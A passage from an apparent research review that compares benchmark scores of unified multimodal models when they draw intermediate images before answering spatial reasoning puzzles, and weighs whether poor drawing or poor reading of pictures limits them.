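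Drawing first usually lowered the score further. The table shows the seven models with comparable results for both conditions. Each cell gives the scores for answering directly and for drawing first, in that order, in percent.

| Model | All questions | Multi-step spatial reasoning | Maze | Sliding puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | 32.0 → 31.9 | 22 → 29 | 4.3 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| OneCAT-3B | 31.2 → 28.8 | 32 → 39 | 8.4 → 7.4 | 11.2 → 3.1 |
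| Ovis-U1 | 32.2 → 24.2 | 12 → 27 | 13.4 → 0.3 | 33.4 → 0.7 |
| MIO | 20.7 → 19.0 | 21 → 32 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| BAGEL | 35.8 → 36.1 | 26 → 25 | 2.1 → 28.1 | 0.9 → 19.5 |
| Show-o2 | 31.6 → 26.6 | 27 → 30 | 14.2 → 17.8 | 13.7 → 18.3 |
| ILLUME+ | 29.5 → 27.1 | 28 → 29 | 6.9 → 12.9 | 4.0 → 0.0 |

Wen and colleagues report consistent gains on spatial intelligence, illusions and tasks with several rounds of drawing, but the figures only partly support this. Six of the seven models improved on multi-step spatial reasoning, which is fairly consistent, though two of them gained three points or less. Four improved on mazes and three on sliding puzzles. Across all the spatial questions, drawing first helped three models and hurt four.

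The gains on illusions mostly come from comparing unified models with the models they were built from, not from comparing answers with and without drawing. On two illusion subtasks with detailed scores, drawing first raised scores about as often as it lowered them, and few scores were above 25%.

BAGEL's gains on mazes and sliding puzzles are the largest in the table, but they need some caution. The procedure alternated between drawing and deciding for as many steps as the puzzle needed, which looks like the leak in VGAU-Diag. Zhu and colleagues also object that earlier evaluations scored individual moves, which gives credit to answers that overlap with the solution but don't solve the puzzle. On their own easy mazes, BAGEL solved 6.6% with step-by-step drawing and 5.0% after they removed the leak.

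Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 5, how well each picture followed the instruction and how well the final answer fitted the picture. All fifteen systems rated this way scored lower on following the instruction. Wen and colleagues conclude that errors in the pictures often carry over into the answers. The two ratings use different criteria, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that the systems are worse at drawing than at using what they drew.

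The strongest drawings in that comparison came from GPT-4o working with OpenAI's image generator, but they did not improve accuracy. On geometry questions, the drawings averaged 4.69 for following the instruction and 4.72 for agreeing with the answer, yet the system got 27.0% right, the same as GPT-4o without drawings. On spatial questions, the ratings were also high (4.35 and 4.34), but accuracy fell from 36.0% to 27.0%. The ratings may be too high because GPT-4o was judging pictures made for its own reasoning.

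### Reported gains for SenseNova-U1.5

*SenseNova-U1.5* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for an open unified model released in September. Like its predecessor SenseNova-U1, the model learns directly from pixels and words, without the separate encoders that BAGEL uses. It scored 68.2% on VBVR-Pro-Bench, a test of reasoning through generated images, compared with 56.4% for Google's Nano Banana Pro (also called Gemini 3 Pro Image), 50.7% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 15.4% for ThinkMorph.

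These scores show that SenseNova-U1.5 does well compared with other models that solve problems with pictures, but not whether the pictures helped, because the comparison doesn't include a version of the model that reasons in words alone.

A comparison with SenseNova-U1 is more informative about the role of drawing. Diao and colleagues focused on image generation and editing, and the new model draws much better, but its ability to answer questions about pictures hardly changed.

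| Test | SenseNova-U1 | SenseNova-U1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following editing instructions (GEdit-Bench, English) | 7.47 | 8.26 |
| *BabyVision* | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| RealUnify, mental tracking | 63.0% | 84.0% |
| RealUnify, navigation | 40.0% | 52.0% |
| RealUnify, mental reconstruction | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| Uni-MMMU, jigsaw | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Uni-MMMU, maze | 28.6% | 17.3% |
| Uni-MMMU, geometry | 24.2% | 15.0% |

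The RealUnify and Uni-MMMU rows test whether generating images helps a model answer questions. Tracking and navigation scores improved a lot, while maze and geometry scores fell, and both models scored zero on Uni-MMMU's sliding puzzles. If poor drawing were the main obstacle, the scores should have risen fairly evenly. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that better drawing helps on only some tasks.

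Diao and colleagues conclude that generated images can act as an intermediate representation that supports reasoning. The tracking result is compatible with that, but confirming it would require running the same model on the same questions with drawing blocked. Gao and colleagues ran this test on the MathCanvas model, and its performance barely dropped.

### Is the problem making the picture or using it?

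Zhu and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck is models' ability to use pictures. Wen and colleagues attribute more of the problem to inaccurate drawings, and See2Think's study of drawing tools also found that drawing was the weakest stage. Zeller and colleagues found both faults in the same models. Differences in the models and kinds of picture studied explain much of the disagreement.

The open unified models read images so poorly that the quality of the picture hardly matters. Zhu and colleagues point out that these models did worse with their own grid than with a correct one in only 12 of 48 comparisons. That is a weak argument by itself, because a model that solves nothing with the correct grid can't do worse with its own. MammothModa2, for example, scored zero on five of the six tasks with the correct grid. But the comparison does show that correct pictures wouldn't fix these models'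 poor performance.

For a stronger model, the two faults can be about equally large. Nano Banana 2 averaged 45.0% on the easy puzzles with its own grid and 72.5% with a correct one, so bad drawing lowered its score by 27.5 points. Even with the correct grid, it was 27.5 points short of a perfect score. Qwen3.6-Plus solved every easy maze with the correct grid, so it only needed to draw better on that task.

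Not all the remaining errors come from misusing the picture, because a model with a correct grid still has to plan the moves. GPT-5.4 solved 58% of the hard Sokoban puzzles with the grid and 2% without it, and the 42% it failed with the grid could be failures of planning. Zhu and colleagues attribute all the remaining errors to weak visual understanding, which is too narrow. The oracle images in *MentisOculi* are a better test of reading because they already contain the plan. Bad planning therefore can't explain why the unified models failed to copy a solution from them.

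The kind of puzzle also matters. Parking and Rush Hour are nearly the same game, but Parking has its cars on an eight-by-eight grid. Given the picture and reasoning in words, GPT-5.4 solved 90% of the medium Parking puzzles, which need 8 to 16 moves. GPT-5.1 couldn't reliably beat chance on Rush Hour puzzles that need a single move. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.4 is the newer model and Parking counts each one-cell step as a move. The gap is still very large, which fits the idea that these models struggle with layouts that are hard to write down.

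Coordinate grids work well on puzzles made of cells, but this doesn't show that they would help as much on other puzzles. A grid drawn over the tilted cars of Rush Hour would help a model roughly locate each car, but not predict where a sliding car will stop. A picture of the next state would show the stopping point directly. So far, unified models draw such pictures too unreliably and read them too poorly to benefit.

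### Models missing from these tests

Most of these results are about models from 2025 and the first half of 2026. The newest models in the three benchmarks that answer only in text are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, and the newest image model is Nano Banana 2. None of the benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models. SenseNova-U1.5 and GPT-Image-2 came out too late for *MentisOculi* and *UniG2U-Bench*, and VGAU-Diag doesn't include them.

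Newer models might gain more from pictures because they read them better, or gain less because they need them less. The VGAU-Diag results are mixed. GPT-5.4 reads puzzles better than Qwen3.6-Plus, but on medium puzzles it gained only 13 points from the correct grid, compared with 53 for Qwen3.6-Plus. On medium mazes, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the grid, solving 76.6% instead of 83.3%. On medium Sokoban, however, the grid raised its success rate from 3.3% to 60.0%.
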